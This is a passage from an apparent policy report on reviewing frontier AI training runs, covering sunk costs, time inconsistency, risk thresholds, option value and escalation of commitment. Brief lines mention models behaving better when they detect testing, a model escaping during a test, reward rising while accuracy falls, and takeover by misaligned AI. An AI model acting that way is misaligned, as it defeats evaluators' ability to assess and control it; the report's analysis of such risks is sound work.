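Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that always picks the best action for the current situation can end up with worse results than one bound by a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. Once houses stand there, the best response is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build there unless a law forbids it, and the government pays for the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient choice is to let everyone use it freely, but inventors who expected that would have had less reason to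 invent.

In the worked example, a regulator that could make the developer wait for the first review would refuse the run, leaving society at zero. If the regulator can review only after the money is committed, it correctly approves the run, and society ends at −2.

The developer gains by spending first only if the risk is between 0.4 and 0.8 percent, and if it misjudges the regulator's estimate, it loses its $4 billion. Even a modest chance of a strict review could deter it. With the company's figures above, the developer gains $1.7 billion if it can finish and loses $4 billion if it can't, so it would not start the run if it thought the chance of a halt was above about 30 percent. With a reuse value of $0.8 billion, the threshold rises to about 35 percent because a halt would cost the developer less.

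A regulator would find it hard to carry out a threat to count the sunk $4 billion. It would have to halt training when finishing the run was $2 billion better for everyone, and developers may well doubt that it would do so.

American courts faced this problem with nuclear plants in the 1970s. In the D.C. Circuit's *Coalition for Safe Nuclear Power v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1972), opponents of a partly built plant wanted construction suspended during an environmental review. The court observed that each further sum invested "tilts the balance away from the side of environmental concerns". In this report's terms, each extra $1 billion of unrecoverable commitment raises the break-even probability by 0.1 percentage points. Although the judges noted that the builder was proceeding at its own financial risk, they told the commission to consider, before letting construction continue,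 how much the extra spending might affect the final decision.

Six years later another court had to rule on the accounting itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had allowed work to begin at Seabrook, New Hampshire, while it was still comparing the site with alternatives, and it had decided to use the actual cost of completing the plant in that comparison. Opponents argued that this gave weight to money already spent. Chief Judge Coffin (1978), in *New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the comparison "not only reasonable but necessary", because the public has an interest in cheaper power. He was nevertheless troubled that it encouraged the builder to sink as much money as possible into its preferred site. (When the commission warned the companies that they might be wasting their money, the lead company sped up, according to Time's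 *The Endless Seabrook Saga*.)

Coffin left the treatment of sunk costs unchanged and proposed controlling when construction could proceed. The commission could be careful about issuing construction permits before it had approved a site, and it could suspend permits it had already issued. This resembles Kydland and Prescott's law against building on the flood plain. The same court reaffirmed its ruling on sunk costs the following year. Campbell (1979), in *Seacoast Anti-pollution League v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, records that one commissioner, outvoted two to one, saw Seabrook as a lesson in the dangers of building before an impartial review was complete.

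A footnote in the 1978 ruling fits the formula less well. It says that a partly built site gets no advantage over the option of abandoning the project altogether, and halting a training run is more like abandoning a plant than moving it. The footnote is consistent with the formula if it means that past spending is no reason in itself to finish. But if it means that a regulator must set the full cost of the plant against abandonment, the reviewer in the worked example would have to halt the run and lose 4 instead of 2. The 1972 court seems to have taken a different view, since it weighed environmental harm against the economic cost of abandonment, which grows as construction proceeds.

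Coffin also accepted that some spending has to come before any review, because a regulator can't assess a site that nobody has studied. The $10 million that the example developer spends on small models before March 2027 is similar, because a reviewer would need the results. Signing the $600 million computing contract is much more like starting construction, but no American or European regulator can currently make the developer wait before signing it.

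## Estimating benefits, harms and the value of waiting

The rule in the previous section requires estimates of a benefit *B*, a harm *H* and a probability *p*. A developer can forecast part of *B* from the sales of its earlier models, although customers also gain value that doesn't appear in its accounts. *H* and *p* are much harder to estimate, because the worst harms people fear from AI have never happened.

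Economists often put a monetary value on deaths using the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to reduce small risks of dying. In the United States it is around $10 million. At that rate, the $1,000 billion harm in the earlier example equals about 100,000 deaths, and the deaths of all 8 billion people would equal a harm of $80 million billion. A net benefit of $4 billion could then justify a training run only if its chance of causing human extinction were at most one in 20 million.

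Economists who study AI as a whole often find much larger risks tolerable, mainly because they credit it with transforming everybody's standard of living.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. In his simpler model, each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT). All the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the final amount forever. Expected welfare is highest when society stops at the consumption level *c*\* where

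$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Here *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

If *g* is 10 percent and *δ* is 1 percent, society should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent chance of extinction.

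If *δ* is 2 percent, *g*/*δ* falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't use the AI at all. Jones says he made up both values of *δ*, and the choice between them changes how long society should use the AI from 40 years to zero.

His second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the moment of adoption. The greatest risk worth taking is one minus the ratio of welfare without AI to welfare with it:

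| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is above 1, the welfare a person gets from consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth adds little. The gains from longer lives don't run into that limit. With *γ* at 2 and infinite consumption, giving the future more weight by lowering the discount rate reduces the tolerable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't extend life, but raises it from 30.4 to 91 percent if it does.

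Jones leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting for it. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, so their cutoffs would be lower.

These cutoffs apply to the combined risk of all the runs needed to reach the good outcome, not to each run. If it took 100 equally risky runs, a limit of 4.9 percent on the total risk of extinction would allow about 0.05 percent per run. A reviewer who allowed 4.9 percent for every run would accept a 99 percent chance of extinction by the end.

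Results from later work in the same style differ widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the tolerable one-off risk at 0.28 percent, but finds no tolerable level if the danger keeps growing with consumption. It also estimates that society should give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the danger, even under some of the lowest probabilities experts give.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how high the risk of killing everyone could be before building superintelligent AI would shorten the average life of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if the AI cured ageing. If building it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so the cutoff for *x* is about 97 percent. If the AI added only 20 years to the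 original 40, the cutoff would be about 33 percent.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that such a calculation can be technically correct while assuming away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the view on its own, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. That seems fair, but a government with duties to children not yet born could hardly use the 97 percent figure.

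### Learning before adopting

In Jones's model, society knows the risk from the start and learns nothing more about it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) includes learning. Each industry in its model can use an old technology of quality *Q*_O or a new one of quality *Q*_N, which grows faster. With probability *μ*, the new technology will lead to a disaster, which arrives at a rate *λ*. The disaster damages every industry that is using the new technology, and with probability *η* an industry can't switch back to the old one. The longer the economy goes without a disaster, the lower *μ* becomes.

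An industry should switch to the new technology when

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(d - \alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output today, with *α* measuring how well the new technology suits the industry. The right side is the chance of a disaster that leaves the industry unable to switch back, multiplied by the loss from being stuck with the new technology forever. That loss is the old technology's forgone output plus the amount by which damages (*d*) exceed the new technology's output. The *g* terms are growth rates, and *ρ* is the discount rate. If every industry could switch back, *η* and the right side would both be zero, so the planner waits only because some of the harm is irreversible.

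In their example, the chance of a disaster is 20 percent, half of the industries can't switch back, and damages are one to five times output. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. The faster technology starts spreading sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18 by their formula, but it reaches the most dangerous industries later because its potential damage grows with its abilities. When damages are smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

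Private firms adopt new technology too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. Industries may also adopt it in the wrong order, since those that could do society the most harm are not always those that would suffer most. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that vary by industry, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous industries.

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that making firms pay for harm after it occurs works better in many scenarios than restricting them in advance. Liability would work poorly for the harms considered here because they far exceed what a company could pay.

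For frontier AI, the weakest assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is probably that society learns at the same rate however little it uses the technology. Nobody can test a system that hasn't been trained. They accept that early use might teach something, and suggest that this could justify experiments in a few industries. Their argument is about use, so it supports releasing a system slowly more than it supports not training one, unless training is dangerous or someone steals the trained system.

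### The value of a later decision

Option value is the gain from being able to decide later, with better information. It depends on learning something before taking an irreversible step. A training run can be irreversible in two ways, since the developer can't get its money back and nobody could undo a catastrophe the run might cause. Before the developer signs its contracts, both are reasons to wait. Once it has signed, waiting can no longer save the money, so only the possible harm is still a reason to wait.

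Suppose a run has a benefit of $9 billion, a total cost of $5 billion and a possible harm of $1,000 billion. There is a 75 percent chance that the model is fairly safe, with a probability *p* of causing the harm of 0.1 percent, and a 25 percent chance that it is dangerous, with a *p* of 2 percent. The average *p* is 0.575 percent, so the expected harm is $5.75 billion. Without a later review, the run is worth 9 − 5 − 5.75 = −$1.75 billion, and the developer shouldn't start it.

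Now suppose that the developer holds a review after spending $2 billion and learns from it which kind of model it has. If the developer stops the run, the freed computing capacity has no other use.

| Kind of model | Chance | Finish ($bn) | Halt, nothing owed ($bn) | Halt, 1.5 still owed ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly safe (*p* = 0.1%) | 75% | +3 | −2 | −3.5 |
| Dangerous (*p* = 2%) | 25% | −16 | −2 | −3.5 |

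The developer finishes the model if it is safe and halts the run if it is dangerous. The run is then worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 2 = +$1.75 billion, so the review makes a bad project worthwhile. If the developer owes $1.5 billion of the remaining $3 billion even if it halts, the value falls to +$1.375 billion.

These figures assume that no harm can occur before the review. The gain would disappear if 35 percent of the dangerous model's risk came before the review, or 27.5 percent with the $1.5 billion owed. Some harms, such as misuse by customers, can't happen until release. Others could happen sooner, if staff start using a partly trained model or if it escapes during a test.

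Learning the answer before spending anything would be better still, because the developer would then start the run only if the model were safe, for an expected value of $2.25 billion. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the benefit by less than about $0.67 billion, or $1.17 billion if the alternative is the contract with $1.5 billion owed. A contract that is expensive to leave therefore strengthens the case for investigating before signing.

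In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply similar reasoning to governments. They argue that the case for keeping options open is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible.

### What a mid-run review can learn

A real review won't reveal *p*. Suppose instead that it uses a test that catches a share *s* of dangerous models and wrongly flags a share *a* of safe ones, and that the developer halts whenever the test flags a model. With nothing owed, the run is worth

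$$-1.75 + 3.5s - 3.75a$$

| Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Value of the run ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +1.75 |
| 80% | 10% | +0.675 |
| 60% | 10% | −0.025 |
| 50% | 0% | 0 |

A test that misses half of the dangerous models adds nothing to the value of not starting, even if it never raises a false alarm.

The easiest evidence to obtain at a checkpoint is the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, which a reviewer can compare with the forecast from scaling laws. Early measurements like this can be good predictors of a run's outcome. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) completed 23,788 training runs of small image-recognition networks, each with 15 passes through the data. Using the training settings and measurements from the first five passes, they explained 92 to 99 percent of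 the variation in final accuracy. They still advise against halting runs automatically based on such predictions.

They studied networks far smaller than a frontier model and predicted performance, not danger. A loss curve mainly helps a reviewer revise *B* and the remaining cost. Halting a failing run may save money whatever its risks, but a run that matches its forecast could still produce a dangerous model.

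Training scores can also mislead. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about small runs, describes a model whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. In another case, the ranking from a 36-question test changed when Verma used 500 questions. The margin of error for a score near 50 percent is about 16 percentage points with 36 questions and about 4 with 500. Reviewers in a hurry could easily make the same mistake of relying on too small a test.

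Tests of particular abilities bear more directly on *p*. If a half-trained model can already help someone build a weapon, the finished one probably can too. Failing such a test is weaker evidence that the finished model will lack the ability, because abilities sometimes appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in early versions of GPT-3. In the $810 million example, a review in June 2028 would also come before the reinforcement learning in August and September, which may add much of the model's skill at long tasks.

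Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes using checkpoints to find out how predictable training is. A developer would forecast the model's abilities beforehand and compare the forecasts with test results during training. If the forecasts are repeatedly wrong, the reviewer has reason to trust the next one less, even if no test has found anything dangerous. This seems more achievable than measuring *p*, though it depends on the developer writing down specific forecasts.

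No test of a checkpoint can cover what attackers will try after release, whether someone will steal the weights, or what the model will do with access that the testers didn't give it. A model may also behave better when it can tell it is being tested. The rate of bad behaviour in a test also differs from *p*, because a catastrophe would probably come from a situation unlike the ones tested. For example, if a model behaves well in 3,000 independent trials, a reviewer can be about 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.1 percent of situations, but only for situations like those trials.

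*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, argues that governments should stop development before anyone trains systems with dangerous abilities, because the field has no reliable way to predict those abilities. On the numbers above, stopping is right if tests catch fewer than about half of the dangerous models, but nobody has measured that share for frontier models.

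### What delay costs

Delaying AI development also delays its benefits. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 7 million in six weeks. If a six-week pause delayed cures for most causes of death by six weeks, millions more people would die. A pause by one company would probably delay such cures by much less, because other companies would keep working and its own researchers could make up some of the lost time.

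Bostrom also calculates how long people alive today should want to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The answer is usually between zero and a few years. The wait is longest when research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow research achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. A 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life.

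Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, and finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be worth taking. Houlden (2024) added pauses to Jones's model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in some of the cases. A reviewer who relies on such a model should probably have someone else run it too.

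The most detailed recent study of slowing down is Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. It models a company that divides its compute between customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The danger in each month is

$$\lambda = [\,h + k \times \text{speed}\,]\,e^{-S}$$

The first term, *h*, is the danger from using a model at the current level of ability, and this danger adds up for as long as people use the model. The second is the danger of each step to a stronger model. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

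The figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development runs at full speed for 18 months. It also judges that a system of safety reviews could cut this to 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to achieve this reduction, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. The study therefore assumes both the 40 percent figure and the research productivity derived from it.

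Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy can meet both limits. If it is 69 percent as productive, one workable policy is to put all compute into safety research for a year and then develop at the original pace, while spare compute still goes to safety. The risk falls to 8 percent, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the regulator can be sure that research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of safety work is enough and the five-year loss falls to 4.1 percent.

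Slowing down can also raise the risk of catastrophe. If safety research achieves nothing, cutting the compute for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people live with each dangerous model for longer. Making researchers work with older models raises it by 16.8 points. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points in this case, because the company's compute keeps growing, which lets the company pass through the most dangerous stages faster later on. Gan warns that this last result would change if moving faster made each step more dangerous.

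These results concern a whole period of development, but they suggest that the value of delaying a single run depends on how the time is used. Six weeks spent on security or better tests may be worth far more than six weeks of simply waiting.

### Rivals

Developers often argue that if they stop, somebody less careful will take their place. The earlier run with a *p* of 0.6 percent was worth −$2 billion before any commitment. Suppose that if the developer refuses it, a rival may carry out a similar run with a *p* of 1 percent, worth −$6 billion. Refusing is then better only if the chance of being replaced is below one in three. If the rival is equally careful, refusing is better unless replacement is certain.

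This assumes that going ahead would stop the rival's run, which is often doubtful. If the rival will train its model either way, the risk from that model shouldn't affect the developer's decision. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that finishing the run would keep someone else from starting one.

Sales that the developer loses to a rival during a delay are mostly not a loss to society either.

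### Setting a limit on risk

A company or regulator could decide in advance how much risk is too much, instead of weighing costs and benefits for every run. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish such risk thresholds from the capability thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks. One risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

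Risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they concern the harm itself, but they are harder to apply because nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and, for now, base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to set a risk threshold.

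The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it for "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). But *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

In aviation, where risk thresholds are mature, American rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD.AI article on discussions at the AI Action Summit, cautions against drawing an analogy between aviation and AI. Engineers can test aircraft parts separately and learn from an enormous number of flights, whereas AI has no comparable record.

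The period a risk threshold covers matters as much as the percentage. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that limit for a year would together create a risk of about 30 percent. Gan's slightly higher ceiling would allow a risk of up to 77 percent over 30 months, although the policies that meet it produce much less risk.

A regulator could set a limit before the contract is signed and keep to it. Unlike the break-even probability, this limit would not reward a developer for spending first, but it would sometimes halt a run that was worth finishing. It would also ignore the benefit *B*, so a model for cancer research and a slightly better chatbot would face the same limit.

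### Whether to use numbers at all

The simplest objection is that nobody knows the numbers. Gan contrasts the AI Futures Project's 75 percent with a forecasting group's 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and with surveys of AI researchers that had medians of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates cover different events and periods, and none is for a single run, so dividing them among runs requires another guess. The result may look precise but reflect little more than the opinions of whoever chose the inputs.

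Some opponents of regulation argue that the benefits of AI are certain and the dangers speculative. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now for existential risks. It replies that precaution in international law calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of protection, and not for proof that the benefits of protection exceed the costs. Under that approach, a regulator could compare a checkpoint test with a six-week delay without putting a price on extinction, but would still need some idea of how much each reduces the risk. The benefits of any particular run are also much less certain than the benefits of AI in general.

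Average benefits and harms also don't show who bears the risk. A developer's shareholders can gain from a training run that endangers people who never agreed to the risk. We can't determine whether that is acceptable by adding up the gains and losses in money.

The best reply to all of this is that a decision implies an estimate of *p* even when nobody writes one down. In the earlier worked example, approving the run before any commitment makes sense only if *p* is below 0.4 percent. A reviewer can ask whether anyone can defend an estimate that low without having an exact one. If every plausible estimate is above 0.4 percent, the run should not start. If the estimates fall on both sides, the reviewer can use the calculation to work out what better evidence would be worth. In the option-value example, a developer could pay up to $1.75 billion for a review that reliably told a safe model from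 a dangerous one and still do at least as well as if it never started the run.

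## Why developers and reviewers keep going after money is spent

A board that votes to finish a half-trained model may be right, because stopping then saves little, as the break-even formula shows. It may also be reasoning badly, or have a good reason that the formula omits, such as keeping a promise to a partner. Or managers may have spent the money early to leave the board no sensible alternative. These cases need different remedies, even though the vote looks the same in each. For example, training reviewers to reason better won't stop a developer from spending early to secure approval, because that tactic relies on reviewers reasoning well.

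### Experiments on escalation

Psychologists use the term escalation of commitment for the mistake of putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10 million, while others were told that somebody else had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, good or bad, and divided another $20 million between the two lines. Students gave the chosen line the most money when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

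Staw tested the effect of responsibility and kept the amount already spent at $10 million in every version. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, varied the amount. They asked students to imagine running a company that was building a plane invisible to radar, a $10 million project. With 90 percent of the work done, a rival began selling a faster and far more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10 percent of the money. Arkes and Blumer told a second group that the company had spent nothing so far and could use its last $1 million to build such a plane, and only 10 of 60 said they would.

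The comparison isn't quite fair, because $1 million finishes a $10 million plane in the first version and buys a $1 million plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and repeated the second version with a $10 million budget. Again 10 of 60 said yes. But that group had to spend ten times as much as the first group to get its plane, which is a good reason to answer differently. Error probably explains much of the gap, since the finished plane would still be worse than the rival's, but the experiment can't show that error explains the whole gap.

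Another of their results may matter more for reviews of training runs. Students who had already spent the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for students who hadn't. A reviewer who made the same mistake would overestimate the benefit *B*, and leaving the sunk cost *S* out of the calculation, as official guidance requires, wouldn't correct that.

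Studying economics didn't seem to help either. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between a $100 ski trip and a $50 trip they would enjoy more, having paid for both. About a third chose the $100 trip, whether or not they had taken an economics course, and even when an economics teacher handed out the question in class.

Arkes and Blumer think people continue mainly because stopping would look wasteful. They also draw on prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses. In this theory, someone who has already lost a lot feels a further loss less keenly and dislikes turning a possible loss into a certain one. A board that halts a run has to announce a certain loss, while finishing the run leaves some hope of avoiding it.

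### How well the findings have held up

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) combined 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. In decisions about whether to continue a project, larger past investments raised willingness to continue by an average of 0.44 standard deviations. If willingness follows a bell curve, a typical person with a large past investment is more willing to continue than about 67 percent of people with little or none. Familiarity with economics again made no significant difference.

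Past spending had a larger effect on continuing a project when a long time had passed since the first investment. That is a little worrying for training runs, because developers sign for hardware a year or more before pretraining. But the effect seemed smaller in people who weren't students. Roth and colleagues also warn that many of these experiments measure a mixture of things, including a wish to finish what is nearly complete.

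*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found a large sunk cost effect, which was stronger for information technology projects than for others. A training run is more like a software project than a non-IT one, but the experiments mostly used imaginary projects.

Staw's result has held up less well when repeated. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers repeated the experiment with 365 participants in Polish and reported in Economics and Business Review (2021) that personal responsibility made no difference. Participants put more money into the line that was doing better. However, the team left out a step in which Staw's students wrote a short justification of their first choice. That might matter, because a company that approves a large run will usually have justified it at length. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an online record of attempts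 to repeat the study, lists this failure and one mixed result. A later preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

Experiments with real stakes tend to find small effects or none. Arkes and Blumer ran one by selling theatre season tickets at three prices chosen at random. Buyers who paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets for the first five plays, while those who got a discount used about 3.3, but the difference had faded by the second half of the season. In *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) point out that a higher price may have made the plays seem better. They avoided this problem by telling 1,806 people the range of possible ticket prices for a paid counting task before setting each person's price at random. Paying $2 more kept people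 at the task only 1.1 minutes longer, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations. In a second experiment, on YouTube, making people watch longer advertisements had no significant overall effect on how long they spent with the video.

Both of those experiments concern using something already paid for. *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2020) is closer to a mid-run review because its participants decided whether to put a second payment into a project. The researchers didn't find the usual bias. Białek's team notes that the same participants showed the ordinary sunk-cost effect when answering hypothetical questions and the reverse when making actual choices.

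The effect appears fairly reliably in imaginary scenarios and much less reliably in actual behaviour. None of the experiments involved an AI company, a board of directors or a sum close to the cost of a frontier run. The experiments are a reason to check for the error at a review, but they don't show how often AI companies make it.

### Whether a fresh reviewer would help

If personal responsibility causes escalation, one remedy is to bring in a reviewer who didn't approve the run. Arkes and Blumer tested a similar idea by describing the plane project as another company's. The share of people who would finish it fell from 85 to 64 percent, still far above the 5 percent who would start it. In eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Olivola (2018) found in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* that other people's past investments also influence choices. An outside reviewer is probably better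 than the executive who signed the contract, but may still be reluctant to halt a run because the company's money would seem wasted.

*Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which the sunk-cost effect was smaller when continuing would hurt other people. This weakly suggests that reviewers might be less prone to the error when judging whether a model has dangerous abilities than when judging whether it will make money.

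Scheduling reviews alone doesn't ensure that failing projects get stopped. Companies that develop new products often have several points at which managers can stop a project, but Schmidt observes in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* that managers often let projects with poor forecasts continue. The products then fail on the market at a much higher cost.

### Good reasons to take past spending into account

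McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to let past spending influence a decision. They give three kinds of reason: what the spending reveals, how stopping would affect a reputation, and limits on money or time.

What a developer learns from work it has already paid for can be a reason to stop or to continue. Suppose a developer is trying to fix a fault in a model, and each month of work costs the same. If the fix is certain to come within ten months and is equally likely to come in any of them, the chance of success in the coming month is 10 percent at the start and 20 percent after five failures. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the method can't work at all, and that otherwise it has a 20 percent chance of success each month. The chance of success in the first month is still 10 percent, but after five failures the chance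 for the next month is about 5 percent. The developer has spent the same amount in both cases, but it should be more willing to pay for another month than it was at the start in the first case, and less willing in the second.

*Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes that the sunk-cost habit began as a substitute for memory. A person who has forgotten why a project looked promising can use the amount they paid as a clue. A company that keeps written records shouldn't need that clue.

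A reputation for finishing projects can be worth money. If finishing a run costs a developer $40 million more than halting it, but halting would lead its supplier to charge 10 percent more on the next $600 million contract, the developer saves $20 million by finishing. Society may not gain, because most of the higher price would be a transfer to the supplier. An executive may also reasonably want to finish a run to protect their own career, but this is bad for the shareholders.

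Past spending can also limit what a company can afford. A developer with $200 million left might be able to finish a mediocre model for $150 million but not to start a much better one for $810 million. If the mediocre model would be worth more than $150 million, the developer should finish it, even though the company would switch to the better one if it could borrow the money.

An outsider can test each of these reasons against evidence that doesn't depend on the company's sincerity:

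| Reason the company gives | Evidence that would support it | Sign of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The run is going well | Test results that would persuade someone who had spent nothing | The expected benefit rose after the contract, with no new results |
| A halt would hurt its reputation | A named supplier or lender, and the worse terms it would offer | Nobody outside would learn of the halt |
| It couldn't afford another run | Cash and borrowing limits in its accounts | Plenty of cash |

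Dated forecasts are the most useful of these records, because without them a company can revise its expectations upwards and sincerely believe it always held them. An evaluator with good access could also run a version of Arkes and Blumer's experiment on the company's own reviewers. Half would get the full file, including test results, remaining costs and reuse value, and the rest would get the same file without the amount already spent. If the first group were much more willing to continue, the company would have to explain why the past spending was relevant.

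### Spending early to win the review

Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who told a magazine in 1981 that the trick was to get more plants under construction before the anti-nuclear movement noticed. Once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground, he said, "no one in their right mind will stop us". Arkes and Blumer present this as an appeal to an irrational habit, but it could work just as well on a rational official. Even an official who treats sunk costs as irrelevant, as Arkes and Blumer insist they are, has a reason to continue, because a nearly finished plant costs little to finish.

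The same strategy could work for a training run. In the earlier example, a $5 billion run has a 0.6 percent chance of causing $1,000 billion in harm, and the developer would bear only a small part of that harm. The developer first chooses whether to wait for a review or commit $4 billion, and the regulator then decides how to respond.

| Developer | Regulator | Result for developer ($bn) | Result for society ($bn) |
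|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Refuses the run | 0 | 0 |
| Waits | Allows the run | +1.7 | −2 |
| Commits $4 billion | Halts the run | −4 | −4 |
| Commits $4 billion | Lets it finish | +1.7 | −2 |

Solving the game starts with the second move, which is the regulator's. If the developer has waited, the regulator refuses, because zero is better than −2. If the developer has committed the money, the regulator lets it finish, because −2 is better than −4. The developer can predict both responses, so it compares zero from waiting with +1.7 from committing, and commits.

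Economists call the regulator's problem time inconsistency. The regulator's best plan beforehand is to stop every run like this one, but when the time comes to act, stopping is no longer best. The regulator may have been sincere when it announced the plan. Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example has the same structure, and the official in it also makes no mistake at any step.

A regulator that does make the sunk-cost mistake is even easier to exploit. In this example, the developer has spent $3 billion of the $4 billion. If the regulator wrongly counts half of the money already spent, or $1.5 billion, as a reason to continue, it would let the run finish at any risk up to 0.95 percent, instead of 0.8 percent. Early spending therefore helps the developer whether or not its reviewers are rational.

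### When a funder can't refuse more money

A related problem can arise inside a company, between a research team and the executives who fund it. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe the situation of state firms in socialist economies, which overspent because they expected the state to rescue them. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explained how a funder can end up rescuing those it funds even if it cares only about money.

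Suppose a team knows whether its plan for a new model is good or poor, but the executives can't tell. The first stage costs $300 million either way. A good plan then yields a model worth $500 million. A poor one needs another $200 million and yields a model worth $250 million.

The team first proposes a plan. If it turns out to be poor, the executives must decide whether to pay the extra $200 million. They will pay, because they get a model worth $250 million and would otherwise get nothing, even though the company loses $250 million on the whole project. The team's members foresee that the executives will pay, so if they enjoy building models and don't bear the losses, they will propose poor plans as well as good ones.

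Refusing to continue a poor plan that had already started would cost the company $300 million, $50 million more than finishing it. But if teams believed the executives would always refuse, they would stop proposing poor plans, and the company would save far more than that. Teams have no reason to believe this, because once a plan has started, the company loses less by finishing it.

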